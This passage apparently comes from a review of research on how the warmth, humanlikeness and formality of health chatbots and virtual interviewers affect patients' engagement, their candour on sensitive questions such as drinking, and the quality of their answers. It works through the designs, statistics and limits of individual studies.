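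Bellur thought this was a drawback in a risk assessment, because people who feel comfortable may not act, but potentially useful in a virtual coach meant to reassure people. The weekly symptom chatbot could have a similar problem. If its chatty manner makes patients feel safe, they may see less reason to come back, even if they enjoyed the conversation. The experiment measured only the students' feelings and intentions, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

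A friendly tone could also affect the data. Suppose a chatbot asks a patient how worried she is about her heart after ten minutes of friendly chat. She might truthfully report little worry, and her doctor might take that as a sign that she has few symptoms. Her answer would be accurate, but the conversation would have helped to ease her worry.

The six versions also differed in how much they referred to the student's earlier answers. The least interactive gave no sign of an ongoing exchange, the next repeated each answer in a box, and the most interactive used phrases such as "previously, you mentioned". Unexpectedly, students found the version designed to be least interactive the most interactive. Comstock's *Study looks at how interactivity, tone affect engagement with digital health tools* reports that the researchers suspected its uncluttered screen felt more like texting. Students who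 felt that the tool's messages depended on their answers tended to have better attitudes and intentions about their health. So patients' impression that an agent is responding to them may matter more than how many phrases developers add to create that impression.

### Is moderate warmth best?

It is tempting to conclude that a health agent should be warm, but not too warm. To test this, an experiment needs at least three levels of warmth, since comparing two can only show which of them is better. The travel-planning experiment by Rahman and Desai, whose medium agent got the best ratings, had three levels of personality. Here are some of the results, with 50 people in each group:

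| Personality | Trust (out of 7) | Intention to adopt (out of 7) | Finished the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.30 | 4.31 | 44 of 50 |
| Medium | 5.79 | 5.26 | 41 of 50 |
| High | 5.52 | 4.58 | 45 of 50 |

The medium agent did significantly better than the low one on all six ratings, but significantly better than the high one on only two, intelligence and likeability. Its leads over the high agent in trust and intention to adopt could have been due to chance. The evidence that a strong personality puts people off is therefore weaker than the evidence against the low setting.

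Rahman and Desai also changed all of the "Big Five" personality traits together: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. The low agent's prompt therefore gave it little diligence, cooperativeness or calm, as well as little sociability, so it wasn't simply neutral or reserved. Most people would probably prefer almost any other assistant. A plain, competent agent with no added warmth would have been a fairer comparison for a clinic, because a clinic might actually use one.

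Alternatively, the medium agent may have succeeded because it resembled its users. Users' own trait scores were usually closer to the medium setting than to either extreme, and users whose personalities were closer to their agent's tended to rate it higher. Similarity explained little about the ratings once the researchers accounted for the three settings, but it overlapped too much with the settings for the experiment to separate the two explanations cleanly.

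Better-liked agents didn't have more finishers. The medium agent had the fewest, but differences this small could easily be due to chance, and the average number of turns was similar in all three groups (23 to 25). Most participants who didn't finish ran out of time under a ten-minute limit. Participants were also paid, so they had little reason to quit if an agent annoyed them. It is still a reasonable guess that moderate warmth works best for patients, but this should be tested by varying warmth separately from the other traits.

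### A month with Laura

An MIT trial published in 2005 shows how far liking an agent and using it can diverge over a longer period. It tested FitTrack, a program to help people exercise more, in which an animated adviser called Laura spoke with a synthetic voice and users chose their replies from menus. The researchers randomly assigned 101 generally healthy adults who wanted to become more active to a friendly Laura, a businesslike Laura, or a version with no adviser. Everyone could record their activity and read about walking for exercise, and those with an adviser also talked to her for about ten minutes a day for 30 days.

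The friendly Laura made small talk, joked, responded to feelings and referred back to earlier conversations. She also addressed users more familiarly and appeared to stand closer to them. The businesslike Laura gave the same exercise advice without most of these behaviours. The trial tested them together, so it can't show which ones mattered.

People liked the friendly Laura more than the businesslike one (5.21 against 4.61 out of 7) and felt a stronger bond with her. At the end of the month, 69% of the friendly Laura's users chose the menu option "Take care Laura, I'll miss you" over a plain "Bye", compared with 35% of the businesslike Laura's users. They also wanted to continue working with her more than the other group did, both then and two weeks after the conversations had ended. Three of them pleaded with the researchers to leave the system running.

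But participants' desire to continue using FitTrack as a whole was about the same in all three groups (3.00 with the friendly Laura, 2.92 with the businesslike one and 2.93 with none). The friendly Laura's users didn't exercise significantly more either. In the last part of the month, they reported an average of 9,523 steps a day from their pedometers, while the businesslike Laura's users reported 10,435. The friendly Laura's users looked at slightly more of the optional reading (1.39 pages per session against 1.16), but not significantly more.

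The friendly manner also didn't noticeably reduce dropout. Eighty-nine of the 101 participants finished the month, and those who left were spread equally across the groups. With only 12 dropouts, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. Participants also got $25 for completing it and could keep their pedometers, which gave them a reason to stay whatever they thought of Laura. We therefore can't conclude that warmth has no effect on retention. The trial does show that people can become attached to an agent and say they want to keep talking to it, yet still do no more of what it encourages.

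Many participants complained that Laura repeated herself, although the developers had tried to vary her scripts, and a few said the repetition made them less motivated to exercise. One recalled that by the end, when giving some replies, "I could tell what she was going to say". Language models can vary their wording much more easily, but they also tend to reuse certain phrases. A patient who reads "I'm sorry to hear that" every Monday for two months may find it more irritating than a plain question.

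### Coming back to a chatbot

*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) also followed people for several weeks, with a chatbot that coached them on physical activity and either did or didn't express empathy. People trusted the empathetic version more. Step counts, intention to follow the advice and perceived usefulness also tended to be higher with that version, but the added empathy didn't have strong effects.

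People's reactions may also have changed over time. As the weeks passed, they tended to rate the chatbot as more empathetic (p = 0.053) but to be less interested in using it (p = 0.104), though neither trend reached the usual threshold for significance. If both trends are real, a clinic that tracked only empathy ratings would miss the decline in interest.

Letting an agent remember the patient is one way to make it warmer over repeated visits, but this can backfire. Rowe's *The AI doc will see you, if that's OK with you* describes an experiment by researchers at Penn State and the University of California, Santa Barbara, in which 295 people talked online with a human doctor, an AI doctor or a doctor assisted by AI. Of these, 223 returned for a second session with the same doctor, who either used their first name and recalled what they had said before, or asked again what to call them and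 repeated the questions about their medical history. People tended to find it intrusive when the AI doctor used their name and remembered their history.

The 72 people who didn't return can't have been reacting to this familiarity, because it began only in the second session. The experiment would have needed a third session to show whether feeling intruded upon keeps people away. It also combined two kinds of familiarity. Patients might be happy for software to remember that they take blood pressure tablets but dislike being called "Susan" by it.

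A chatbot that seems to forget what users tell it can also put them off. *Insights on Designing the MINT (Micro-Interventions for Navigating Tension) Chatbot System* describes how researchers responded to using their own stress-management chatbot for four weeks. They logged their moods and wrote reflections, but the chatbot gave little sign of doing anything with these entries, and the effort came to feel pointless. They rarely wished for more empathy, but they wanted signs that the chatbot was using what they told it, such as a reference to an earlier conversation or a short summary of patterns in their answers.

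These were a few researchers reflecting on their own design, so their experience doesn't outweigh an experiment with 223 people. Still, it suggests something a clinic could easily try. The weekly chatbot might say, "Last week you rated your pain 6 out of 10. How would you rate it today?" This shows the patient that somebody kept her answer, without using her first name or expressing sympathy. But reminding her of the 6 may bias today's answer towards it, so a clinic that cares about accurate scores might prefer to show the comparison after she has answered.

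How the agent asks for attention also matters, and results from a single session can be misleading. In one experiment, compared with ruder, more annoying interruptions, polite ones tended to make people less likely to comply at that moment but more likely to keep using the agent in the long run. A clinic that compared two reminder messages for a week might choose the pushier one and get more answers at first, but have more patients stop using the agent by the end of the second month.

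The time an agent takes may matter as much as its manner. In three field trials of systems that collected self-reported health data, the time people had to spend on the system predicted whether they kept using it, despite incentives to continue. Empathic remarks add to that time. If an agent puts a 12-word sympathetic sentence before each of 41 questions, the patient must read almost 500 extra words at every visit.

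## Are patients more candid with a warmer, more humanlike agent?

A patient can answer a weekly chatbot for two months and understate her drinking every time. A warm agent might lead her to report it more accurately because she trusts the agent, or to understate it even more because she wants the agent's good opinion. *Voice-Based AI Feedback in Higher Education* (2026) makes both predictions for spoken interviews with students, in which a voice agent could draw richer answers but also more socially desirable ones. Since the theory allows either result, we need experiments with questions that people would rather not answer truthfully.

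### Students report their drinking

Schuetzler and colleagues asked students the same four questions through a human interviewer, a web survey and four versions of a scripted chatbot. They recruited 198 people from an introductory course at a large US university and analysed the 165 who passed attention checks, whose average age was 20.8. A 34-year-old man in professional clothes interviewed some students face to face, keeping a neutral manner and writing their answers on a form. Others filled in the survey in a computer lab with privacy screens, and the remaining 114 used the chatbot in the same lab.

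Some of the chatbots had an animated face, and some gave replies that depended on what the student had typed. If a student's favourite outdoor activity was swimming, a responsive chatbot wrote, "Water sports are fun. How often do you go?" A generic one asked everybody, "What else do you enjoy doing?" This difference lasted only through the opening small talk. All the chatbots then asked about alcohol, diet and exercise in the same way. These are the average answers:

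| Interview | Drinks in a typical week | Days intoxicated in the last month | Servings of fruit and vegetables yesterday | Days exercised in the last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human interviewer | 3.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Responsive chatbots | 4.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Generic chatbots | 5.9 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Web survey | 5.4 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 3.1 |

Students reported significantly less drinking to the human interviewer than to the chatbots as a whole. They also reported less drinking to the responsive chatbots than to the generic ones. Their answers about diet and exercise did not differ significantly, which suggests they adjusted their answers mainly when they had something to hide.

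The evidence for a difference between the chatbots is weaker than it first looks. Schuetzler and colleagues report p-values of 0.110 for drinks and 0.019 for days intoxicated, but these come from one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test seems fairer, because a responsive chatbot could plausibly have made students more candid rather than less. Doubling the p-values for a two-sided test gives about 0.22 and 0.04, so the gap in drinks could easily be due to chance.

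In the researchers' main analysis, which combined the two alcohol questions and adjusted for age and sex, responsiveness did have a significant effect (−0.79 on a standardised scale). But the analysis also included a term for chatbots that were both responsive and had a face. Under the usual interpretation, the −0.79 applies only to chatbots without a face, and the estimate for chatbots with a face is −0.24. The experiment was too small to show whether the face really made this difference.

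Students reported more to the generic chatbots than to the web survey, especially about getting drunk. This is also hard to explain if social presence was all that mattered, because the survey had the least of it. Perhaps a generic chatbot keeps people typing without making them feel watched, or perhaps some students exaggerated for fun. Much of the difference could also be due to chance, because the groups were small and individual answers varied greatly.

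Nobody checked how much these students really drank. Because they were randomly assigned, the groups probably drank about the same amount on average, so the interview probably caused the differences in what they reported. But random assignment can't show which group's reports were most accurate. Schuetzler and colleagues acknowledge that the students who reported more may have been exaggerating, accurate or still under-reporting, yet they conclude that the more capable agent gets less accurate information. The experiment doesn't establish this, though it is a reasonable guess if most of the students were inclined to understate their drinking.

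The researchers meant to vary whether the chatbot seemed to understand, not how warm it was. But the responsive chatbot's "Water sports are fun" is also friendlier than a stock question, and its "I've wanted to try hiking for a while now" makes it sound like a fellow student. So the lower figures could be a reaction to being understood, to friendliness or to an apparent peer.

### Telling more and looking better

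Rhim and colleagues (2022), in *Application of humanization to survey chatbots*, found that adolescents disclosed more to a humanlike chatbot than to a less humanlike one, but their answers also showed more social desirability bias. The researchers tested the two survey chatbots on 59 adolescents of middle-school age. The humanised version introduced itself, addressed respondents by name, varied its response speed and echoed their answers. The adolescents found it more humanlike and more satisfying, and spent longer with it.

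A patient can disclose more to a warmer agent and still be less truthful about some topics. She can write three paragraphs about her sleep, for example, and still understate her drinking. A boy might tell the friendlier chatbot about a quarrel with his brother and then, because he is enjoying the conversation, be more tempted to say that he never lies to his parents.

Rhim and colleagues introduced all four humanlike features together, so we can't tell which ones mattered. Using respondents' names is particularly hard to interpret because it is friendly but also reminds them that their answers could be traced to them. Some of the bias may therefore have come from feeling less anonymous, in which case a warm chatbot that never used names might not have caused that part.

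### Who people think is listening

*It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) kept an agent's warmth the same and varied whether people thought a human was controlling it. The interviewer, SimSensei, was an animated woman who spoke aloud, nodded, and responded to bad news with remarks such as "I'm sorry to hear that". She asked about symptoms, including how easily participants got a good night's sleep. The researchers told some participants that she was an artificial intelligence, and others that a colleague in another room was watching, listening and choosing her lines. Separately, they varied whether a person or software actually controlled her.

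The researchers recruited 239 adults through Craigslist and analysed data from 154, after excluding sessions that had gone wrong and participants who did not give the expected answer about who controlled the interviewer. Participants who thought they were talking to a computer reported less fear of being judged than those who thought a person was in control (16.5 against 18.6). They also scored lower on a questionnaire measuring impression management, which is how far people present themselves in a flattering light (56.3 against 59.8). Judging by the averages and standard errors, both differences are about 0.4 standard deviations. Who really controlled the interviewer made no significant difference to either score.

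One participant in the puppet group said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." USC Today, the university's news site, reported that people were more honest about their symptoms when they thought no human was observing. But the conference paper contains only questionnaires that people filled in after the interview, and nobody compared their answers with their true symptoms. Excluding people who didn't believe the story also makes the groups less comparable than random assignment would have. The experiment still shows that people can feel less judged by a sympathetic agent if they believe no person is watching.

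A clinic's patients know that a doctor may eventually read what they write, but this may not cancel the benefit. Gratch and colleagues describe an older survey technique in which an interviewer asks a question aloud and the respondent writes the answer on a sheet that goes into a sealed envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know somebody will read the sheet later. Being observed while answering seems to have a separate effect. The patients in the Boston study of AMIE did not have that privacy, because a physician was following each chat live.

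But the benefit may not last over repeated conversations. Gratch and colleagues cite work by Vardoulakis in which patients gave more socially desirable answers over time to a virtual human but fewer to a text-based system. People who become attached to an agent, as many of Laura's users did, may have more reason to present themselves well to it. This could make answers less accurate at a clinic that uses such an agent to ask about drinking every week.

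Introducing a chatbot as a person can also make people write more. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues in which 22 adults discussed topics such as health, work and social life with two identical chatbots. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called "Sam". People wrote longer answers to Sam, although most suspected that both were chatbots. However, their answers to D12 expressed stronger positive and negative emotions.

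This needn't contradict Gratch and colleagues, who measured fear of judgement, not the length of answers. People may have replied more fully to Sam out of habit, since one-word answers would be rude when talking to a person, but kept the more emotional parts to themselves. The topics were also fairly neutral, and a question about cannabis might have produced a different result.

Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, found that people were less willing to disclose health information to a chatbot than to a doctor. They asked 373 people online to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" The wording was the same for everyone, but the imagined listener was either a doctor in the room, a doctor on a chat screen or a chatbot.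 Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 for the doctor in the room, 4.23 for the doctor on the screen and 3.85 for the chatbot. People's sense of being free from social restraint did not differ significantly between the three listeners.

It is hard to know how much the human listener mattered here, because many people who saw the doctor on the screen apparently didn't believe they were chatting with one. When asked whether they thought they had chatted with a machine, they gave an average of 5.12 out of 7, not far below the 5.92 for the chatbot. People may also be poor at predicting their own behavior. Alsaad and colleagues' participants expected to tell a doctor in the room the most, but Schuetzler and colleagues' students reported the least drinking when they actually sat across from somebody.

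A patient who doesn't fear a chatbot's judgement might still refuse to tell it that she hears voices, because she worries about where the information will go or doubts that the chatbot will respond appropriately. Alsaad and colleagues suggest that a lack of trust may explain their result, though they didn't measure trust.

### A cheerful interviewer and a reserved one

*Comparing Data from Chatbot and Web Surveys* (Kim, Lee and Gweon, 2019) cites a study in which people were more likely to confide in a reserved, assertive agent than in a warm, cheerful one. The original study, *Confiding in and Listening to Virtual Agents* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), is much less conclusive, although it seems to make the comparison that developers of health agents need.

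Li and colleagues worked with a firm that was hiring. Of the applicants who completed a long text interview, 157 talked to Kaya, who was cheerful, used emoticons and chatted about herself, and 159 talked to Albert, who was calm, terse and rarely made small talk. Kaya's picture showed a cheerful woman and Albert's showed a serious man. About four in five applicants were men, and they may have responded to Albert's sex as well as his manner. Applicants also rated both interviewers as calm, so the two tones overlapped more than the researchers intended.

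The researchers used an impression management questionnaire, in which people rate statements such as "I sometimes tell lies if I have to." Higher scores mean a more flattering self-description. Applicants scored 12.68 with Albert and 12.93 with Kaya. The difference was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and which interviewer applicants had did not significantly predict their score. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe applicants as more honest with Albert.

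Albert did do significantly better on a separate measure of willingness to confide. In one part, the interviewer suggested what the applicant's biggest weakness was and asked whether the applicant agreed. The applicant could then share that weakness with the hiring manager, a different one or none. Applicants scored highest if they disagreed with the suggestion but shared it anyway. They were then sharing something about themselves that they thought was false, which looks more like obedience than candour. On the rest of the measure, applicants scored highest if they shared controversial opinions they weren't confident about.

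Applicants were also more willing to follow Albert's other suggestions, so he may simply have been more persuasive. Persuasiveness wouldn't necessarily help a health agent, because a patient might accept its suggestion that she had "about ten" drinks even if the number was wrong.

Applicants who trusted their interviewer more also described themselves in more flattering terms, whichever interviewer they had. Li and colleagues suggest that people want to impress those they trust, such as their parents. If so, building trust won't necessarily make patients more honest. But some people may rate both themselves and the interviewer generously, which would produce the same correlation even if trust had no effect.

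A job interview also gives people an unusually strong reason to look good. Kim, Lee and Gweon found that the adolescents in their survey liked a casual, friendly chatbot, and suggest that the recruitment setting may explain why job applicants preferred the assertive agent. Patients usually have less to gain by impressing a symptom chatbot, although someone hoping for a transplant or an insurance payment might have just as much.

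### Humanlike faces and humanlike words

Other experiments on humanlike agents have also had mixed results. *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues* (Chen, Li and Ham, 2024) lists more than a dozen. Humanlike features increased disclosure in some, reduced it in others and made no difference in others. Part of the inconsistency may come from treating a humanlike face and a humanlike way of speaking as the same thing.

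In one experiment, Sah and Peng gave a website humanlike pictures, humanlike language or both. People disclosed less with the pictures, which made them more aware of how they might look to others, and more with the language, which made the website seem more sociable. Pickard and Roster found that people disclosed more to an agent without a face than to a human or an agent with a humanlike face. But Stock and colleagues found the most disclosure to a highly humanlike chatbot, so a face doesn't always make people disclose less.

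Survey researchers have found similar effects with sensitive questions. Kim, Lee and Gweon report that in a 2003 study by Tourangeau and colleagues, people disclosed less about topics such as cocaine and marijuana when a web survey's interface was more humanlike. Lind and colleagues later found that people disclosed more to a computer voice than to an animated or human interviewer. The face that Schuetzler and colleagues used had no significant effect, but it was a looping animation that didn't react to what the students wrote. People may be more self-conscious when a face seems to be watching them.

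Chen and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which people read about a hypothetical chatbot and reported how likely they would be to give it information. Participants were more willing to disclose information when the chatbot had a humanlike conversational style, especially if it also looked humanlike. This was partly because a humanlike style made the chatbot seem more secure. Like Alsaad and colleagues, Chen and colleagues measured intentions in an imagined situation, and people don't necessarily tell the truth to a chatbot that seems secure.

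### Interviewers that run on language models

Most of these agents followed scripts. Language models are responsive by default, so if responsiveness made the students hold back, today's agents might make patients hold back more. But a user in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) felt "no shame or judgment" with a chatbot, and couldn't help feeling judged by a real person. In *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, some of the 41 people interviewed about using a chatbot for sexual health expected it to make embarrassing questions easier to answer. These accounts suggest why people might be candid, but neither study tested whether they were.

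The early telephone experiments have the same limitation. In *AI Telephone Surveying*, Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025) had an AI interviewer call 104 members of a US survey panel, all of whom had earlier chosen to take surveys by phone. In the second of two rounds, 70 people picked up. Twenty-nine hung up during the introduction, in which the interviewer identified itself as AI, and 30 finished the survey. Most people who took a follow-up call said they felt at least as comfortable with the AI as with a human interviewer. But a human made the follow-up calls, so some people may have understated their preference for the AI out of politeness. The people who hung up early might also have been the least willing to confide in the AI.

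In *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), Tirumala, Jain and colleagues argue that decades of research on automated surveys give good reason to expect more candour on sensitive topics. They also point out an important weakness of AI voice interviewers, which usually turn speech into text before the language model processes it and so lose the speaker's tone of voice. A nurse might notice a long pause before a patient says "six", but the model would receive only the number. Some members of both research teams work for VKL Research, the company that built the telephone interviewer.

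In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents knew they were talking to an artificial agent and rated it as polite and impartial. They rated its compassion lower, though still above the middle of the scale. This combination could suit sensitive questions, since people may care more that an interviewer is impartial than that it sounds caring. But the ratings don't show whether respondents were more candid as a result.

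People still seem to be polite to these systems. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) examines the AI interviews in which people felt least comfortable. Those who disliked discussing sensitive topics such as discrimination often didn't tell the interviewer, but flagged the questions and left notes in a survey afterwards. A clinic that read only its chatbot's transcripts could easily assume that an uncomfortable patient had nothing to report.

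A similar problem arises when an agent asks people to confirm its interpretation of their answers. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026), chatbots categorized free-text answers during the survey. They made slightly more false positive errors, assigning categories that didn't apply, because some respondents tended to agree with them. This supports the earlier worry about AMIE's summaries. If an agent records "light social drinking" and asks whether that is right, a heavy drinker can agree without making up a lie.

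An agent may also get more answers without getting more honest ones. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) cites work by Kaiyrbekov and colleagues in which AI phone agents left fewer questions unanswered than web forms did, but carried a greater risk of asking leading questions. A patient who would have skipped the alcohol question on a form might feel she has to give a caller an answer. If she gives an inaccurate one, it will mislead the clinic more than a blank would have.

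*Talking surveys* (Krajcovic, Demcak and Kuric, 2026) assigned 80 UK adults to talk to either a photorealistic video interviewer or a text chatbot, both running on language models. People gave the video interviewer more detailed answers but weren't significantly more satisfied with it. The study deliberately left social desirability bias out of its analysis, describing it as an established trade-off, so a clinic couldn't use the result to decide whether to put a face on an agent that asks about drug use.

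None of these experiments varied a language-model interviewer's warmth and compared people's answers to sensitive questions, so we don't know whether Schuetzler and colleagues' result would hold for language models. People may now be so used to chatbots that a responsive one no longer makes them self-conscious.

### Sensitivity, judgement and anonymity

The most consistent pattern in these experiments is that the listener matters more when the question is sensitive. Chen and colleagues report that people in a study by Pickard and colleagues preferred to disclose negative, sensitive information to an animated agent and positive information to a human interviewer, but had no clear preference for mildly sensitive topics. Schuetzler and colleagues' alcohol questions weren't very sensitive either. A separate group of 138 students rated how comfortable they would be answering truthfully, averaging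 4.67 out of 6 for drinking and 5.16 for health habits. Questions about suicidal thoughts or domestic violence might show larger effects, or different ones.

How sensitive a question is also depends on the patient. Most students have little reason to lie about eating vegetables, but a man with diabetes whose doctor has told him three times to change his diet may find that question harder to answer than one about alcohol. A developer therefore can't simply use a warm tone for harmless questions and a neutral one for embarrassing questions.

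The second condition is whether patients expect the agent to judge them, which may depend on the kind of warmth it shows. *Conversational, Longitudinal, Ecological Assessment (CLEA)* describes an AI interviewer that gave general encouragement, such as "Thank you for sharing that personal experience," but more often endorsed the opinions, behaviours or feelings participants expressed. The researchers describe this as a tension between building rapport and staying neutral. Endorsement could be a particular problem in repeated questionnaires. If the agent says "Well done for cutting down!" when a patient reports four drinks, she learns which answer earns praise and may find it hard to report fourteen after a bad week.

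An agent can be kind without approving or disapproving of an answer. SimSensei gave everybody sympathetic responses, and people still felt less judged when they thought no human was watching. An agent could use the same words to thank the woman with fourteen drinks for answering, whether she reported two or twenty. This would avoid rewarding the lower number, though none of these experiments tested whether it makes people more candid.

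A clinic can't offer anonymity as easily as a survey company can, because each patient's answers have to go into their record. It could still make patients feel less exposed by not using their names during sensitive questions and not having staff follow the conversation live unless safety requires it. It should also tell patients truthfully who will read their answers and when. Some patients will admit less once they know, but hiding this would be deceptive, and patients who found out might never trust the chatbot again.

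## Does a formal or a casual style draw fuller and more careful answers?

A patient with nothing to hide can still give a poor answer. She might type "about ten" because counting her drinks is a chore, or tick "moderate" for every symptom just to finish. An agent's style could make such shortcuts more or less tempting, but the two main lines of research have conflicting results. In one, a casual chatbot got more varied ratings from Korean teenagers, while in the other, a formal chatbot got more useful written answers from American adults.

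### Measuring effort and detail

Researchers can't watch somebody think, so they look for signs of effort in the answers. For a list of rating items, one such sign is differentiation, meaning how much the respondent varies the ratings. To calculate it, take the share of items that received each rating, square each share, add up the squares and subtract the total from 1. Suppose three patients each rate their difficulty with ten daily activities from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme):

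| Patient's ratings | Calculation | Differentiation |
|---|---|---|
| The same box for all ten | 1 − 1² | 0 |
| One box for five activities, another for the other five | 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) | 0.5 |
| Each of the five boxes twice | 1 − (5 × 0.2²) | 0.8 |

A healthy patient who truthfully reports no difficulty with any of the activities would score 0, which looks like satisficing. A high score can also mislead, because someone who ticked boxes at random would average about 0.72 on this list. The measure can therefore detect people who keep repeating one answer, but not people whose careless answers vary.

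Length is the easiest measure of a free-text answer, but a long answer can be vague, so Cox (2024), in *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging*, also had two people score answers about dental flossing from 0 to 2 for specificity and actionability. A specific answer named an obstacle clearly enough for someone to give advice on it. "Yes" scored 0, "I forget to do it regularly" scored 1, and a parent's answer about hiding the floss from a child and then having trouble finding it scored 2. An actionable answer gave a plan concrete enough to carry out. "I don't know" scored 0, "make it easier" scored 1, and setting an alarm on a phone scored 2.

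Researchers can also count missing items. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, the chatbot was supposed to get a sleep quality rating from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted the item as missing if the participant said only that the sleep was good. When the prompt was in ordinary sentences, users wrote longer messages if it included the phrase about empathy (7.5 words on average, against 5.5 without it), but the records were less complete, as described earlier.

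### A casual chatbot for teenagers

Kim and colleagues recruited 117 Korean adolescents with an average age of 17.8 for a survey about their internet use. They randomly assigned each one to a web form or a chatbot on Facebook Messenger, in a formal or a casual style. These are the average differentiation scores for the 106 who finished:

| | Formal | Casual |
|---|---|---|
| Web form | 0.53 | 0.50 |
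| Chatbot | 0.52 | 0.62 |

The formal chatbot did no better than the web form, and the casual style didn't help on the web form. Only the chatbot and the casual style together made a difference, and this pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

The difference is large compared with how much individuals varied, but the casual chatbot's users did not necessarily answer in a completely different way. Someone who gave five of ten items one rating, three a second and two a third would score 0.62. Moving one item from the third rating to the first would lower the score to 0.54.

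Kim and colleagues changed the grammar of some survey items as well as the tone. The formal chatbot used the survey's original items, some of which were bare phrases such as "To relieve stressful events". The casual one turned these into questions such as "Do you surf the net to relieve kinda stressful events?" It also used emojis, abbreviations and encouragement such as "Way to go!" A full question is easier to follow in a chat than a bare phrase, so part of the casual chatbot's benefit may have come from grammar. One participant's complaint that the researchers had "just moved existing survey to the messenger" fits the formal chatbot.

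The word "kinda" might also change what counts as a stressful event. To check that the two versions asked the same things, Kim and colleagues gave them to ten people, whose answers agreed closely (a correlation of 0.91). This suggests that the surveys match overall, but ten people are too few to show whether each item kept its meaning.

Participants enjoyed the casual chatbot most, rating it 4.17 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for the formal one. But the chatbots took about 27 minutes on average, compared with less than 18 for the web form, even after the researchers excluded five chatbot users who had spread the survey over a day or so. One user complained that the chatbot kept asking similar questions after getting a proper answer. Questionnaires often repeat similar questions to measure the same thing several times, but in a conversation this can make it seem that the agent hasn't registered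 the answer.

### A formal chatbot for health questions

Cox's first study used 187 American workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. Each saw a screenshot of a chatbot helping a customer with life insurance and imagined being that customer. The chatbot asked for the customer's income, credit score or medical history.

When the chatbot asked for medical history, people rated the formal version as more competent than the casual one (5.40 against 4.56 out of 7) and its tone as more appropriate (5.72 against 4.26). For the two financial questions, style made no significant difference, although one person who saw the casual version ask about income found it "too jovial and colloquial for such a topic". But people were no more willing to give their medical history to the formal chatbot (3.48) than to the casual one (3.51).

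In Cox's second study, 156 people talked to a scripted chatbot about flossing. It asked how often they flossed, what made it difficult, and what helped or could help them do it every day. Cox worded these questions the same way in both styles and changed only the text leading up to them, which makes this comparison cleaner than the one with the Korean teenagers.

Most people who already flossed every day had no difficulties to describe, so Cox left out their answers and analysed those of the other 112. The formal chatbot's users described their obstacles more specifically (p = 0.037) and their plans in a more actionable way (p = 0.039), mainly in that fewer of them gave useless answers. Length was almost the same for both styles, averaging about 20 words for the two written answers together, so word counts alone would not have shown the effect.

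The evidence is fairly weak. Both p-values are close to the usual threshold of 0.05, and neither would be significant after a standard correction for testing two outcomes. However, the scorers didn't know which chatbot had prompted each answer, and they agreed well with each other.

Participants rated the casual chatbot warmer than the formal one (5.31 versus 4.71 out of 7) and enjoyed the two about equally. A clinic that chose by patient ratings would probably pick the casual one, and might get more answers like "I don't know" as a result.

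Cox suggests that people may match the effort they see in the chatbot's wording. Someone who reads a loosely worded introduction may feel that a loosely worded answer is enough. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

### Why the results might differ

The two studies had very different participants. Cox studied adults with an average age of 37 who were working for pay, mostly on tasks they would want to finish quickly. Kim and colleagues studied teenagers who already used Messenger, and they warn that the same casual style could put off older people or professionals. Korean speakers also show formality through verb endings, so a change of style may be more noticeable in Korean than in English. The teenagers did notice the change, rating the casual version 7.83 out of 10 for casualness and friendliness and the formal one 3.96.

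The tasks also differed. The Korean survey had 86 rating items, so boredom was probably the main threat to careful answers, and a playful chatbot may have kept people attentive. Cox's participants wrote only two answers and spent about four minutes on the whole study, so they had little time to get bored. They did have to think of something useful to say, and a formal introduction may have signalled that they should answer properly. A symptom questionnaire often combines a long list of ratings with an open question at the end, so a patient could face both problems in one conversation.

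The subject could also matter. Emojis may suit questions about how teenagers use the internet but seem out of place next to a question about blood in the urine. Cox's first study partly supports this, because people objected to the casual tone mainly when the chatbot asked for medical history. But flossing isn't a very sensitive subject, and people rated the two tones equally appropriate for it, so a poor fit between tone and subject can't easily explain why the casual chatbot got worse answers about flossing.

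Finally, the studies used "formal" and "casual" to mean different things. Cox's casual chatbot didn't rely on slang or emojis. It scored 40.5 on the F-score for formality, and the formal version scored 47.5. English telephone conversations score about 36 and informational writing about 61, so even the formal version was only moderately formal. Cox points out that the Korean study compared a casual style with a standard questionnaire, not with a formal conversation. The teenagers may have responded to having a conversation, whatever its style.

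Kim and colleagues therefore didn't test the kind of chatbot most clinics would probably want, one that asks complete questions politely and without slang. It might have done as well as the casual one. To find out, researchers would need to ask patients the same rating and open-ended questions in several styles.

### The effect of follow-up questions

Neither of these chatbots asked people to expand on a vague answer, as a good interviewer would. In Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, the chatbot did. The researchers asked American video gamers for their opinions of two game trailers, using mostly open questions. In total, 282 people finished the survey with a chatbot and 300 finished it on an ordinary online form. These are the averages per person:

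| | Chatbot | Online form |
|---|---|---|
| Words written | 90 | 64 |
| Informativeness (bits) | 283 | 204 |
| Relevance (out of 18) | 15.7 | 14.1 |
| Overall quality (out of 72) | 27.3 | 21.7 |

The informativeness score gives more credit for rarer words. "The" makes up roughly one-sixteenth of ordinary English text, so it counts for about log₂ 16 = 4 bits, while a word that appears once in 1,024 words counts for 10. Here the score adds little information beyond the word count, because the chatbot's users wrote 41% more words and scored 39% more bits. The quality score is more useful. Two people scored each of nine answers from 0 to 2 for relevance, clarity and specificity, and the researchers multiplied the three scores. A completely vague or irrelevant answer therefore scored zero, however long it was.

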